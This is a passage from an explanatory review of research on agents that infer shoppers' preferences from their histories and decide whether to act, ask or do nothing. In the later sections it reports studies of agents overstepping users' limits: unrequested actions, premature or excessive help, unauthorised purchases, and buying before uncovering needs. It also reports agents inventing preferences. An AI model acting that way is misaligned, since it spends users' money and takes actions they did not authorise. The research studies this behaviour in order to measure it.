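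Preference memories drop most dates and addresses, so they can't help an agent find the exact recipe a user read last week. When Yang and colleagues removed the factual memories, success on such requests fell from 62.47% to 28.88% with the model Gemini-3-Flash. On requests that depended on a preference, removing the preference memories lowered success from 45.27% to 37.52%, and removing the factual ones lowered it about as much, to 36.49%. A general description of someone's taste apparently works better alongside examples.

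What an agent fails to store can matter more than how it searches its memory. Yang and colleagues also tested two systems, AWM and ReasoningBank, that store lessons about how to use websites. In one case, a user had repeatedly filtered a company's blog for articles on a product called Moloco Ads. Both systems stored how to apply a category filter, but neither kept the name of the category, so they lost the user's reason for browsing the blog.

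PACMEM's clustering may also group searches that have little in common. If a television search resembles a projector search, and the projector search resembles a search for office equipment, all three can end up in one cluster. The language model would then have to describe a single pattern in purchases made for different reasons.

### Screenshots and changing profiles

*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaptiveAgent, a system that tries to infer a user's preferences only after it receives a task. It stores past browsing sessions as sequences of screenshots. For each request, it uses CLIP, a model that produces comparable embeddings for text and images, to find the past screenshot that best matches the request. It takes that session from the beginning up to the matching screenshot, then repeats the search once to get a second session. A small language model uses both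 sequences to write a short description of the user's preference, which AdaptiveAgent adds to the prompt.

This avoids deciding in advance what will be worth remembering. But the search depends on how pages look, and some choices barely change a page's appearance. Shin and colleagues found that AdaptiveAgent always retrieved the right session for preferences about brand or diet. It retrieved the right session only 5% of the time for whether a user puts products in the basket or on a wishlist, and 35% of the time for how they sort products. PACMEM's log records the click itself, so it should have less trouble with such cases. AdaptiveAgent also stops at the matching screenshot, so it can miss a revealing choice the user made a moment later.

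In *Orion*, Hu, Ge and colleagues (2026) focus more on people who want different things in different situations. Their example is a user who looks for good value in everyday goods but buys high-end electronics. An agent that averages these preferences into one profile will conclude that the user likes low prices, so it will search for a cheap camera.

Orion keeps a global profile, covering things like price sensitivity and favourite brands, and a set of "micro-profiles" for narrower interests. To make the micro-profiles, it groups the user's past purchases and reviews by category. A language model reads up to six records from each group and writes down what the user likes and avoids in that category. Users with 15 or fewer records get only the global profile. For a new request, Orion finds the group whose average embedding is closest to the request and combines that group's likes with the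 global profile's dislikes. It revises this combined profile after every step, adding, changing or dropping preferences as the user responds.

Separate profiles helped considerably. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with a single profile, the accuracy of Orion's results fell from 44.3% to 30.8%, averaged over three kinds of task. In 1997, Ackerman and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about topics. But the starting combination leaves out dislikes that belong to one category. If Orion had filed "never refurbished" under electronics, the rule would be missing from the profile when the agent began looking for a television.

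Orion also differs from the other two systems in how it learns to act. Its profiles come from prompting a language model, as PACMEM's do, but Hu and colleagues trained the model that makes the decisions. They first had it imitate 400 simulated conversations, then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The model got a reward for completing the task, and another language model scored each action from −1 to 1 for how well it fitted the user's profile. This training teaches the agent to use profiles in general, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each new user. But if a profile is wrong, an action can score well and still disappoint the user.

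### Why behaviour doesn't settle what someone prefers

Several preferences can explain the same behaviour, so a better memory can't fully solve this problem. Suppose somebody has bought three refurbished phones. They may want to save money or reduce waste, or they may be buying for children who break phones. Each explanation fits all three purchases, but they lead to different predictions about which television the person would buy. More purchases of the same kind wouldn't help the agent choose between the explanations. It would need to ask, or to see a choice where they make different predictions, such as one between a new phone and a more expensive refurbished one.

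The histories in current tests make the problem look easier than it is. Yang and colleagues used a language-model agent to generate their histories, typically with five to eight visits that all expressed one fixed preference. They didn't allow conflicting preferences of the same type, and they acknowledge that this leaves out changing tastes. Shin and colleagues also used an agent that had been told what to prefer. Two people who were shown 60 of its sessions identified the preference correctly 85.83% of the time on average. So people sometimes misread even behaviour produced specifically to express a preference, and real behaviour has many other causes.

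Gifts can mislead an agent that learns from purchases. A user who buys football shirts every December may have no interest in football and be buying them for a nephew. A single odd purchase might not affect a profile much, but a yearly gift looks like a stable preference. The delivery address or a gift-wrapping option could show that the shirts are gifts, if the agent keeps such details.

Habit is harder to detect. Many people use the same shop because it already has their card details, and PACMEM might well record that shop as a favourite. That matches what they do, but their reason for doing it may disappear once an agent does the shopping. An agent can check ten shops with no extra effort from the user, so if it copies the habit, the user could lose one of the main benefits of having an agent.

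Several people may also share an account. If one of them buys cheap headphones and another buys expensive ones, the average of their purchases describes neither person's preferences. Shin and colleagues tested a more extreme case by giving AdaptiveAgent the history of a different user with contradictory preferences. With Gemini-3-Pro, its success rate fell from 15.62% to 7.50%, about the same as with no history (7.71%). A shared account should do less damage because it also contains the right person's history, but the agent must still work out who is asking.

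Tastes change as well, and an agent can allow for this by giving old evidence less weight. If the weight halves every six months, a purchase from two years ago counts for one-sixteenth as much as one from today. That may be sensible for music, but it would remove nearly all the evidence about televisions, which people buy every few years. A purchase can also satisfy the desire it reveals, so someone who bought a television yesterday is now among the people least likely to want another.

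Finally, people can choose only from what they see, and an agent often decides what that is. Suppose a user likes two brands equally and buys half of whatever the agent shows them. The agent shows brand A 80 times and brand B 20 times, so the user buys A 40 times and B 10 times. An agent that counts only purchases would infer that the user prefers A by four to one. If it then shows A even more often, the apparent preference will grow. Dividing each brand's purchases by the number of times it was shown gives the correct answer, 50% for both, but the agent can do this only if it recorded what it showed. It also learns nothing about a brand it never showed.

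This problem is worse for an agent that buys without asking, because its own choices go into the user's purchase history. Unless it labels those purchases as its own, it may later mistake them for the user's preferences. For example, if it bought a refurbished television that the user kept only because returning it was too much trouble, it could infer from the history that the user was happy with a refurbished television.

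## How accurately do agents infer preferences?

Researchers test how accurately agents infer preferences by giving an agent an invented user's history and an underspecified request, then checking whether it did what that user would have wanted. Three benchmarks published in 2026 take this approach on websites. Access to the history improved results in all of them, but the best success rates ranged from 13% to 63% across the three.

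### Three benchmarks

AdaptArena, from Shin and colleagues, has 480 tasks on three test sites: a shop, a discussion forum and a map. Its ten invented users each have the same twelve kinds of preference, such as a favourite brand, a diet and a means of transport. Each preference appears in just one past browsing session. In one task, the agent must say how long a journey takes, and the right answer depends on whether the user drives, cycles or walks. Half of the tasks depend on one preference and half on two.

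PersonaTrail, from Yang and colleagues, is larger, with 2,524 requests, 317 live websites and 200 invented users. Some requests depend on a recurring preference, such as the genre of book a user usually enjoys, while others refer to a particular past visit. The harder requests involve two or three sites, such as finding a recipe and then ordering the ingredients.

In *Persona2Web*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) gave each of 50 invented users about 2,000 history entries covering a year. Only 3.56% of the entries contain an explicit preference. Each task has three versions. The clearest version of a task might be to find a female doctor near Southside Jacksonville on zocdoc.com, while the vaguest would be to find a doctor of the user's preferred gender, in their usual area, on their preferred website.

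For each benchmark, the table shows the best result with a user history and the same model's results under other conditions. The PersonaTrail rows cover requests that depend on a preference, and the Persona2Web row covers the vaguest requests.

| Benchmark | Model | No history | With history | With the user's true profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptArena | Gemini-3-Pro | 7.7% | 15.6% | 68.3% |
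| PersonaTrail, one site | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 62.7% | not tested |
| PersonaTrail, several sites | GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 26.4% | not tested |
| Persona2Web | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Even the agents that scored zero without a history could often handle the generic part of a request. On PersonaTrail's one-site tasks, GPT-5.4-mini reached a suitable page for the generic request 79.81% of the time. It could find a book, but not in the right genre. The scoring was also strict, since an agent had to use the user's usual website, and a person who wants a mystery novel may not care which site it comes from. But a looser rule probably wouldn't have helped much, because the agent applied the user's preferences only 7.73% of the time. AdaptArena's score without a history is above zero, presumably because some preferences are easy to guess, such as whether a user saves products in the basket or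 on a wishlist.

An agent can fail to find evidence of a preference in the user's history, misread that evidence, choose the wrong preference for the task, or fail to carry out the task on the page. AdaptArena's results give a rough idea of how much each failure matters. When Shin and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Pro only the preference it needed, it succeeded 82.92% of the time, so about 17% of tasks failed even with the right preference supplied. When it was given all twelve preferences and had to work out which were relevant, success fell by 15 points. When it was given browsing sessions instead of the preferences, success fell by a further 53 points, which includes failures both to find the evidence and to read it correctly.

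### Not finding the evidence

In AdaptArena, AdaptiveAgent retrieved the relevant session for 71.88% of tasks. Suppose it had then done as well as an agent that knew the preference, and had done no better than an agent without a history on the remaining tasks. Its success rate would have been

0.7188 × 82.92% + 0.2812 × 7.71% ≈ 62%.

The actual rate was 15.62%, so most of the loss came after the search.

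Agents' searches of a user's history fail more often when the history only implies the preference. In one Persona2Web task, the user wanted the latest standings for their football and baseball teams. The history mentioned the Baltimore Orioles several times but never called them the user's favourite. The agent searched for a "favorite or preferred" baseball team, concluded there was none, and reported only the football results. Kim and colleagues found that nearly half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's personalisation errors with one type of agent were failures to retrieve the right entries.

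Vague searches can fail too. An agent planning a cruise looked up the user's "usual shore excursion preferences" and found nothing useful. After several more attempts, it found the relevant entries by asking about activity type, activity level and price range.

A longer history can make the search harder, because there are more wrong sessions to retrieve. Yang and colleagues found that every system they tested got worse as the history grew. In the worst case they describe, AWM's success rate on requests to return to a page from an earlier visit fell from 34.17% with the shortest histories to 4.01% with the longest. PACMEM also declined but stayed ahead of the others.

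In another test, the agent received the relevant sessions directly instead of searching for them. On preference tasks involving one site, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 53.6% with PACMEM to 84.5%, cutting its failures by about two-thirds. The sessions also recorded which links the user had clicked, so they may have helped the agent navigate as well as understand the preference. On tasks across several sites, success rose only from 25.4% to 27.1%.

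### Misreading the evidence

One of the most common mistakes agents made in AdaptArena was to confuse filtering with sorting. Suppose a user always narrows a list of video games to those for the Xbox One, then asks about the first game on the list. An agent that has misread this habit might sort all the games by price and report on a cheap game for a console the user doesn't own.

On tasks with a single preference, AdaptiveAgent retrieved the right session for filtering preferences 75% of the time, but Shin and colleagues found that the agents' behaviour matched the preference in only 3.3% of cases. Their behaviour matched the user's location in 75% of cases and their phone model in 70%. A location or phone model is usually written on the page, but the agent has to infer which filter the user applied from what changed between screenshots.

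The evidence was mostly clear enough, since two people who looked at raw sessions identified the preference about 86% of the time. This is a fair comparison only for reading the sessions, because the two people didn't have to find the right session first. The agents were also at a disadvantage here, because AdaptiveAgent always used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to read the screenshots. A stronger model might have done considerably better, and so might one that could see the same preference in several sessions.

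Sometimes an agent invents a preference when it finds none. In one Persona2Web task, the user wanted a monitor that met their usual minimum review score. The agent searched the user's history and found no minimum, but it still selected "4 Stars & Up" because it reasoned that the user probably wanted well-reviewed products. Kim and colleagues found that this often happens with ratings and prices. Such guesses are hard to notice because they look sensible. They were less common than failed searches, at least for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

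### Picking the wrong preference

A complete and correct profile can still mislead an agent, because most of it is irrelevant to any one task. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.04% of AdaptArena tasks when it had only the preference it needed, but on 51.04% when it had the whole profile.

Shin and colleagues describe two cases in which an agent applied the wrong preference. An agent looking for blue cheese correctly applied the user's preference for European cheese, but also applied an unrelated sorting preference, which changed the order of the results and led to a wrong answer. Another agent, looking for a USB mouse, ignored the user's relevant preference for gaming products and used a general filtering habit instead.

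Requests that depend on two preferences were much harder than those that depend on one. With AdaptiveAgent, Gemini-3-Pro's success rate was 22.92% for one preference and 8.33% for two. The drop may only reflect having two chances to fail, although Shin and colleagues conclude that combining preferences is a major bottleneck. If an agent gets each preference right 22.92% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should get both right about 5% of the time (0.2292²), which is below the 8.33% Gemini-3-Pro achieved. The other models for which Shin and colleagues report both rates also did at least as well as this calculation predicts.

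However, agents sometimes ignore one of several requirements. In a Persona2Web task about an external drive, agents filtered for the right capacity and port type but ignored the $120 budget, even when the request stated all three.

### Failing to carry out the task

An agent that knows a user's preference can still fail to act on it. In Persona2Web, one agent correctly retrieved that the user was interested in concerts in Los Angeles but searched a ticket site without setting the city. In AdaptArena, agents clicked on things that didn't respond, got stuck in loops, or kept checking pages after they had found the answer.

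Shin and colleagues used an AI judge to identify the runs in which an agent's behaviour matched the user's preference. Gemini-3-Pro completed only 47.37% of the tasks in those runs, and they attribute the remaining failures to execution. This probably overstates how often execution was at fault, because the same model completed 82.92% of all tasks when it had the preference in writing. The judge required only that behaviour be broadly consistent with the preference, so in some of these runs the agent may have been working from a vague or partly wrong description. The figures also imply that 12 of the model's 75 successes, some of them probably lucky guesses, came in runs that the judge marked as not matching the preference.

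Execution matters most when a task involves several websites. With PACMEM, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the user's preferences in 76.23% of PersonaTrail's multi-site preference tasks, but reached a suitable final page in 29.03% and fully succeeded in 19.29%. GPT-5.4-mini applied the preferences in fewer tasks (60.07%) but reached a suitable final page in more (50.98%), and had the highest overall success rate.

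Yang and colleagues also had an AI judge classify PACMEM's failures. Depending on the model, the judge attributed 62% to 96% of them to navigation, meaning that the agent had adequate memories but still didn't reach the right page. This category includes cases where the agent had the user's preference in its prompt but ended on a page that didn't match it. In those cases, the agent may have failed to use the preference or to operate the site.

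In Persona2Web, agents often failed even when requests stated both the website and the user's preferences. The three strongest models had an average success rate of 23.8% on these requests, 16.3% when they had to infer the website, and 7.8% when they had to infer both. These models included o3 and GPT-4.1, which date from 2025. Agents have since become much better at using live websites, so the 23.8% figure is probably out of date. The drop when agents have to infer missing details may have changed less.

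The exact scores on live sites also deserve some caution. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 13% of the vaguest requests in December 2025 but only about 2% when Kim and colleagues repeated the test in March 2026. Its average scores for choosing the website, applying preferences and completing the task all rose, so it is unclear why full success became rarer.

### Results from newer models

None of the three benchmarks has published results for the strongest models of December 2026. The best recent evidence comes from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agents could read a log of 3,051 actions by one invented user.

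Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions. When the log contained the answer to a choice, it chose correctly 76.3% of the time. That is much better than the AdaptArena results, but tasks had about two such choices on average, and an agent with this accuracy would get both right only 58% of the time if the choices were independent. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 47.7% of tasks, but this figure understates how well it inferred preferences because full completion also depended on details it could learn only by asking the user.

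Better models account for only part of the improvement. Each log entry was a sentence describing an event, so agents didn't have to interpret screenshots. Human reviewers had also strengthened weak evidence of preferences in the log, which doesn't happen with real histories.

Ning and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable choices right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. Using the full log didn't improve the results further, though it didn't do the harm that long histories did in PersonaTrail.

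They also separated wrong inferences from missed ones, in which the agent never realised there was a choice to make. For example, an agent buying a television might never consider whether the user would mind a glossy screen. It would then have no reason to search the user's history for an answer, so a better memory system may not help.

### Real histories and changing tastes

Language models generated the histories in all three web benchmarks. Yang and colleagues compared theirs with records of real online shopping, excluding single-click visits. The typical session contained 9 events in the generated data and 8 in the real data, and users returned to a page they had already seen in 73.4% of generated sessions and 71.1% of real ones. This is evidence that the histories have a realistic structure, but it doesn't show that the preferences in them are as faint or inconsistent as real people's.

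In *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), people produced the histories by using a simulated phone, so the records included accidental taps and frequent switches between apps. The agent then received requests such as "modify the meeting time", which it could understand only by knowing about earlier events. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 23.7% of tasks without the history and 73.7% with an organised memory of it. Agents can therefore recover facts from fairly messy records. But a meeting time appears on the screen and has one correct value, so it is easier to recover than a preference.

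*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) reports a small test with real shoppers, predicting which product categories 27 people would shop for from their earlier browsing. With the best of three standard prompting methods, Claude Opus 4.6 found 73% of the categories but also named many that the person didn't shop for. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and wrongly named categories, was 0.567 out of 1. Predicting a category, such as televisions, is easier than choosing the right product within it for a particular person.

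The three web benchmarks also assume that each user's preferences stay the same. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 56 invented users more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appeared, changed or disappeared between tasks. The agents ordered deliveries and booked travel through software tools rather than web pages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with access to the full history, succeeded 45.6% of the time on average. Given the same request and history each time, it completed 65.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 26.7% all four times.

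Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *HabitusMem* that agents act on outdated preferences partly because their memory entries typically don't record how strong the evidence was, when the preference applies or whether it still holds. Their system records all three. If a user orders oat milk for one delivery only, the entry includes that limit, so the agent has a reason not to order it every week. The system outperformed the other memory systems they tested on VitaBench 2.0.

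## When should an agent act, ask or do nothing?

An agent that has learned from a user's history will usually still be uncertain about what the user wants. It can act on its best guess, ask a question or do nothing. The right choice depends on how likely the guess is to be correct and how serious a mistake would be.

### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives the standard analysis of this choice and describes a Microsoft program called LookOut. LookOut read each e-mail the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check. In between, it asked whether the user wanted help.

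To decide where these ranges should begin and end, Horvitz considered four outcomes. The agent either acts or doesn't, and the user either has the goal in question or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility *u*, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, then

value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)

value of not acting = *p* × *u*(don't act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(don't act, no goal).

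The agent should act when the first value is larger. Setting the two equal gives a threshold probability,

*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *B*).

Here *L* is the loss from acting when the user didn't want the action, which equals *u*(don't act, no goal) − *u*(act, no goal). *B* is the benefit of acting when the user did want it, which equals *u*(act, goal) − *u*(don't act, goal). If *L* is nine times *B*, the agent should act only when *p* is above 0.9.

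The probability threshold for acting depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold should then be higher. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold should be lower.

Asking the user is a third option, besides acting and doing nothing. It usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action, but it is a small nuisance when the user does want the action. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range. Below that range, doing nothing tends to be better, and above it, acting does.

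### Buying a television

Suppose an agent has found a television, and *p* is the probability that it is right for the user. Buying the right set is worth 5 to the user, buying the wrong one costs 60, and answering a question costs 1. Doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose also that the answer settles the matter, so that after asking, the agent buys the set only if it is right. The three options are then worth:

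- Do nothing: 0
- Ask: 5*p* − 1
- Buy: 5*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 65*p* − 60

Asking is better than doing nothing when 5*p* − 1 > 0, which means *p* > 0.2. Buying is better than asking when 65*p* − 60 > 5*p* − 1, which means *p* > 59/60, or about 0.983. So the agent should do nothing when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.983, and buy without asking when it is above 0.983.

An agent that couldn't ask should buy whenever *p* is above 60/65, or about 0.923. An agent that can ask needs a higher *p* to justify buying without asking. When *p* is 0.95, for example, buying without asking is worth 1.75 on average, but asking is worth 3.75.

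In general, the lower threshold is the cost of a question divided by the value of a correct purchase. The upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a question to the cost of a wrong purchase. The upper threshold can also be explained by regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. The expected regret of buying immediately is 60(1 − *p*), which equals the cost of a question when *p* is about 0.983. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model how people themselves decide between acting and asking.

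Now suppose the shop offers free returns, so a wrong purchase costs only 3, for the trouble of repacking the set. The upper threshold falls from 0.983 to 0.667, but the lower one stays at 0.2 because an agent that asks avoids the wrong purchase. If a wrong purchase cost 1.25 or less, asking would never be the best option.

The agent should read the returns policy before deciding whether to ask. Even if two televisions cost the same and are equally likely to suit the user, the agent may need to ask only about the one that is refurbished and can't be returned. A free return also helps only if the user notices the mistake before the return period ends.

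### Thresholds that users set

Maes and Kozierok's 1993 assistants compared a confidence score, not a probability, with their "tell-me" and "do-it" thresholds. A score of 0.9 didn't mean that the assistant was right nine times out of ten, so nobody could calculate the right thresholds from how harmful a mistake would be, and users had to find them by trial and error.

Letting users set the threshold directly has one advantage, since few people could say how many needless questions are as bad as buying the wrong television. LookOut also let users set its two thresholds, and Horvitz notes that any such choice implies a set of utilities. By the formula above, someone who sets the threshold for acting at 0.95 is treating a wrong action as 20 times as bad as a question. They might choose a different number if the settings page showed this ratio.

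Microsoft's researchers had tried a similar control in Lumière, the project behind the company's animated Office Assistant. According to *Making Agents Less Annoying*, Lumière's help window had a "volume control" that adjusted how likely the user had to be to need help before the program offered it.

### What overconfidence does

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, which means that things it considers 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the user wants a television, but such guesses are right only 90% of the time. It will buy without asking, for an average result of −1.5. Asking would have been worth 3.5, so overconfidence lowers the average result by 5 per purchase.

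If the 99% had been accurate, buying would have been worth 4.35 and asking 3.95. The agent can gain only 0.4 by skipping the question but lose 5 if it is overconfident. With these numbers, asking is better if there is a 7.5% chance that the agent's estimates are this far off. Underconfidence does much less damage, because an agent that should be 99% sure but thinks it is 90% sure will ask an unnecessary question and lose only 0.4.

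An agent can easily become overconfident. Naive Bayes, for instance, tends to be overconfident when words often appear together. An agent can also be too sure because it has overlooked a choice, such as whether to pick a glossy or a matte screen.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that calibrated estimates are key to good decisions by language-model agents when exploring uses time or other resources. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a measure of uncertainty should also be judged by whether it rises while the agent can still recover. If the agent is buying a non-returnable television, the measure should rise before the agent pays.

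### Choosing what to ask

In the example, the agent asks whether one particular television is right. When a request is underspecified, the agent must usually choose among many possible questions, and the answers will rarely resolve all its uncertainty about what the user wants.

An agent can ask the question with the highest expected information gain, the measure Syskill & Webert used to pick words. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this idea to training by scoring a question on how far the exchange moves the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal. It also argues that language models are bad at asking partly because their training examples tend to reward questions that sound fluent, whether or not the answers would be useful.

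The amount of information a question would provide is a poor guide to whether to ask it, though, because some facts don't affect the decision much. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer a black or a silver frame, and the wrong colour would make the purchase worth 0.5 less to them. The agent has found a refurbished set, and there is a 10% chance that the user would never accept one. Asking about colour would provide 1 bit of information, and asking about refurbishment only 0.47. But knowing the colour would benefit the user by only 0.25 on average, which is less than the cost of asking. Asking about refurbishment would leave the user 3.5 better off on average, after subtracting the cost of asking.

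This difference is the value of information. To calculate it, the agent estimates the best it could do after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the best it could do without asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents ask only when this value exceeded the burden on the user. They tested the method on flight booking, online shopping, medical diagnosis and the game of 20 Questions. It did at least as well as the best confidence thresholds they had tuned by hand for each task, and scored up to 1.36 points of utility higher when questions were a heavy burden. This helps shopping agents because nobody can tune a threshold by hand for every product.

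Asking about preferences doesn't always help. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations. If one action would satisfy every preference the user might have, the agent should take it. For example, it needn't ask which of two video formats the user needs if a suitable television supports both. If each possible preference can be met but no single action meets them all, the agent should ask. If nothing on sale meets the request, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change, such as raising the budget from $600 to $630.

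This rule needs no probabilities, so it is easier to check, but it is also quite cautious. An agent that followed it literally would ask about any possible preference that ruled out its choice, however unlikely. In practice, someone has to decide which possibilities are worth considering, and that again requires weighing the downsides of acting, asking and doing nothing.

Any question the agent asks must also be one the user can answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns against asking users for facts they may not know. Many people don't know whether they need a television with HDR10+, a format for high-contrast video. The agent could instead ask which phone they use to film their children, which they could probably answer, and then look up the format that phone records in.

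### Help nobody requested

Horvitz's rule also covers anticipation, in which an agent starts work that nobody requested. LookOut, an early example, offered to schedule meetings without waiting for a command. The same formula applies in these cases, though the values entered into it usually differ.

The agent knows that a user wants a television if they have asked for one, but if they have only been reading reviews, the probability that they want any help may be 0.1. At that probability, with the values above, the agent should do nothing. A question is also more disruptive in this case because it interrupts something else. If the penalty for asking is 3 instead of 1, the agent should ask only when the probability is between 0.6 and 0.95, instead of between 0.2 and 0.983.

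The fall at the upper end awkwardly implies that an agent should be readier to buy without asking when the user is busy. LookOut mostly avoided this problem because its unwanted actions also interrupted the user, so both they and its questions were more disruptive when the user was busy, whereas a silent purchase doesn't interrupt anyone. It is often sensible to wait, as Horvitz also recommends. LookOut recorded how long people spent on an e-mail before they opened the calendar, and used this to delay its offers, waiting longer for longer messages.

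An agent can also prepare material without showing it to the user, which *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes as a level of help below suggesting. If comparing television prices overnight uses computing valued at 0.1, and the result is worth 2 to a user who wants it, preparing it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 0.05. The agent must then hold the result until the user returns to the subject, because showing it earlier would be a suggestion.

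*PRISM* (2026) separates the chance that the user needs help from the chance that they will accept it. These can differ widely. For example, someone on a phone call may badly need help comparing prices but be unlikely to accept it. The agent intervenes only if the chance of acceptance is above a threshold, which depends on the chance of need and on how bad false alarms are compared with missed chances to help.

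Oh and colleagues describe current research and deployed systems as still largely reactive, meaning that work begins when a user asks for something. But software for more active assistants is readily available. They name OpenClaw and OpenJarvis, open-source frameworks that let people run an always-available personal agent on their own devices. Meta's Muse, which keeps working after the user closes the app, could presumably do similar background preparation.

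### How often the help is unwanted

The most detailed evidence on unwanted help comes from *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in 400 simulated situations from the lives of 50 invented people. The agents could see events in apps such as e-mail, calendar and wallet, and could search databases and files before responding, but nobody asked them for help. Twenty annotators then judged 800 responses from each model, including decisions to do nothing.

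An agent might have access to a calendar that shows an upcoming trip, a database that shows the user lacks some supplies, and a file that states what the agent may buy. The trip and the missing supplies may justify a reminder, but they don't give the agent permission to spend money.

The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all their responses. One response could be both too early and excessive.

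| Model | Acceptable | Did nothing | Wrongly did nothing | Acted too early | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 56.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 19.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 17.3 |

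Across all ten models, the annotators rejected 3,575 of the 8,000 responses. In 2,188 of these, the agent had acted too early or gone too far. That is 61% of the rejected responses and 27% of all responses.

The two best models chose to do nothing in about 30% of cases, and the annotators agreed with them in more than three-quarters of those cases. Most of the other models hardly ever chose to do nothing. Qwen3.8-27B never did nothing when it should have responded, but only because it almost never chose that option.

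These rates may understate the problem in daily life. Pei and colleagues built every situation around a real need, although they also tested moments when it was too early to help. On an ordinary day, the user may need nothing for long periods, which gives the agent more chances to interrupt. The acceptability score also counts every mistake equally, although a premature reminder usually does much less harm than an unauthorised purchase. Reminders or similar prompts made up 69% of the models' responses, and actions with real effects made up 16%.

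More reasoning doesn't necessarily make an agent more restrained. *ProAgentBench* (2026) describes a user who had several browser tabs open and needed no help. A model correctly recognized this when it answered immediately. When it reasoned step by step, it guessed that the user might be doing research and having difficulties, and concluded that they needed information. This is only one example, but *ProAgentBench* recommends answering directly, or sampling several answers and taking the most common, when false alarms matter.

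Correct help can also be unwelcome. Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to react to scenarios in which an agent did unrequested work. Trust fell sharply after the agent went further than the person wanted just once, even if the result was correct. Later good behaviour didn't always restore that trust. Participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted work the agent did while they were away, even if they had to correct the output.

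The television example gives a correct purchase a value of 5 whether or not the user agreed to it. If buying without permission lowers that value by 2 because the user loses trust in the agent, the purchase is worth only 3, while asking first is still worth 4. The agent should then always ask before buying, even if it is certain that the television is right.

Automatic tests may miss the harm done when an agent oversteps the user's limits. Oh and colleagues also ran 23 combinations of model and agent software through simulated periods of 7 to 10 days. An agent's skill at the work was only weakly correlated with how well it respected those limits (*r* = 0.34). When language models judged how much a user would trust each agent, their scores mostly tracked its skill and barely changed when it overstepped.

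Acceptance rates are also misleading on their own. If a user accepts an agent's offer to order printer ink that they were about to order anyway, the agent has added little. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends comparing the result with what would have happened without the agent, and checking whether the agent had authority and whether the user could reverse the action.

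### Visa's shopping test

In November 2026, Visa (2026) published a test of elicitation in shopping. It gave each of 22 models from 12 laboratories three attempts at each of 15 scenarios, for a total of 990 attempts. The products included televisions, laptops and personal care appliances.

The shoppers were simulated too. Each was an agent with a list of needs and volunteered only some of them, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026). A television buyer might need a set that worked with a child's games console, supported the Dolby Vision video format and came with a 30-day return window. In one of Visa's scenarios, the shopper mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended and a membership with a supplier. The model had to find out the rest through conversation, including the budget, the gaming requirements and the need to play family videos in HDR10+.

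To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement on the list and then make the right decision. If no product was suitable, the right decision was not to buy. A model that guessed correctly without asking enough questions failed.

The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst to 82.2% for the best. Visa didn't name the models in its announcement, but Roberts reports that the top two were a Google Gemini model (apparently Gemini 4 Argon) and one of Meta's Muse models. A Claude model came third with 76%, and an OpenAI model came sixth with 64%.

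The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Uncovering those needs was a condition of passing, so the gap doesn't prove that asking more leads to better purchases. The five models that were most expensive to run passed 67.1% of attempts, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%.

Models were also inconsistent. They passed 57.2% of attempts overall, but passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. That second figure would have been about 57% if models had always repeated their first result, and about 19% if every attempt had the same independent chance of passing. So some scenarios were reliably easier for some models, but a model that passed a scenario once could fail it on the next attempt.

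The models still made a purchase in 54% of failed attempts, or about 23% of all attempts. Some of these purchases may have suited the shopper by luck, because Visa also counted an attempt as failed if the model bought before uncovering every need. But with the values in the television example, if even a fifth of these purchases were wrong, the losses would roughly cancel the benefit of all the successful attempts.

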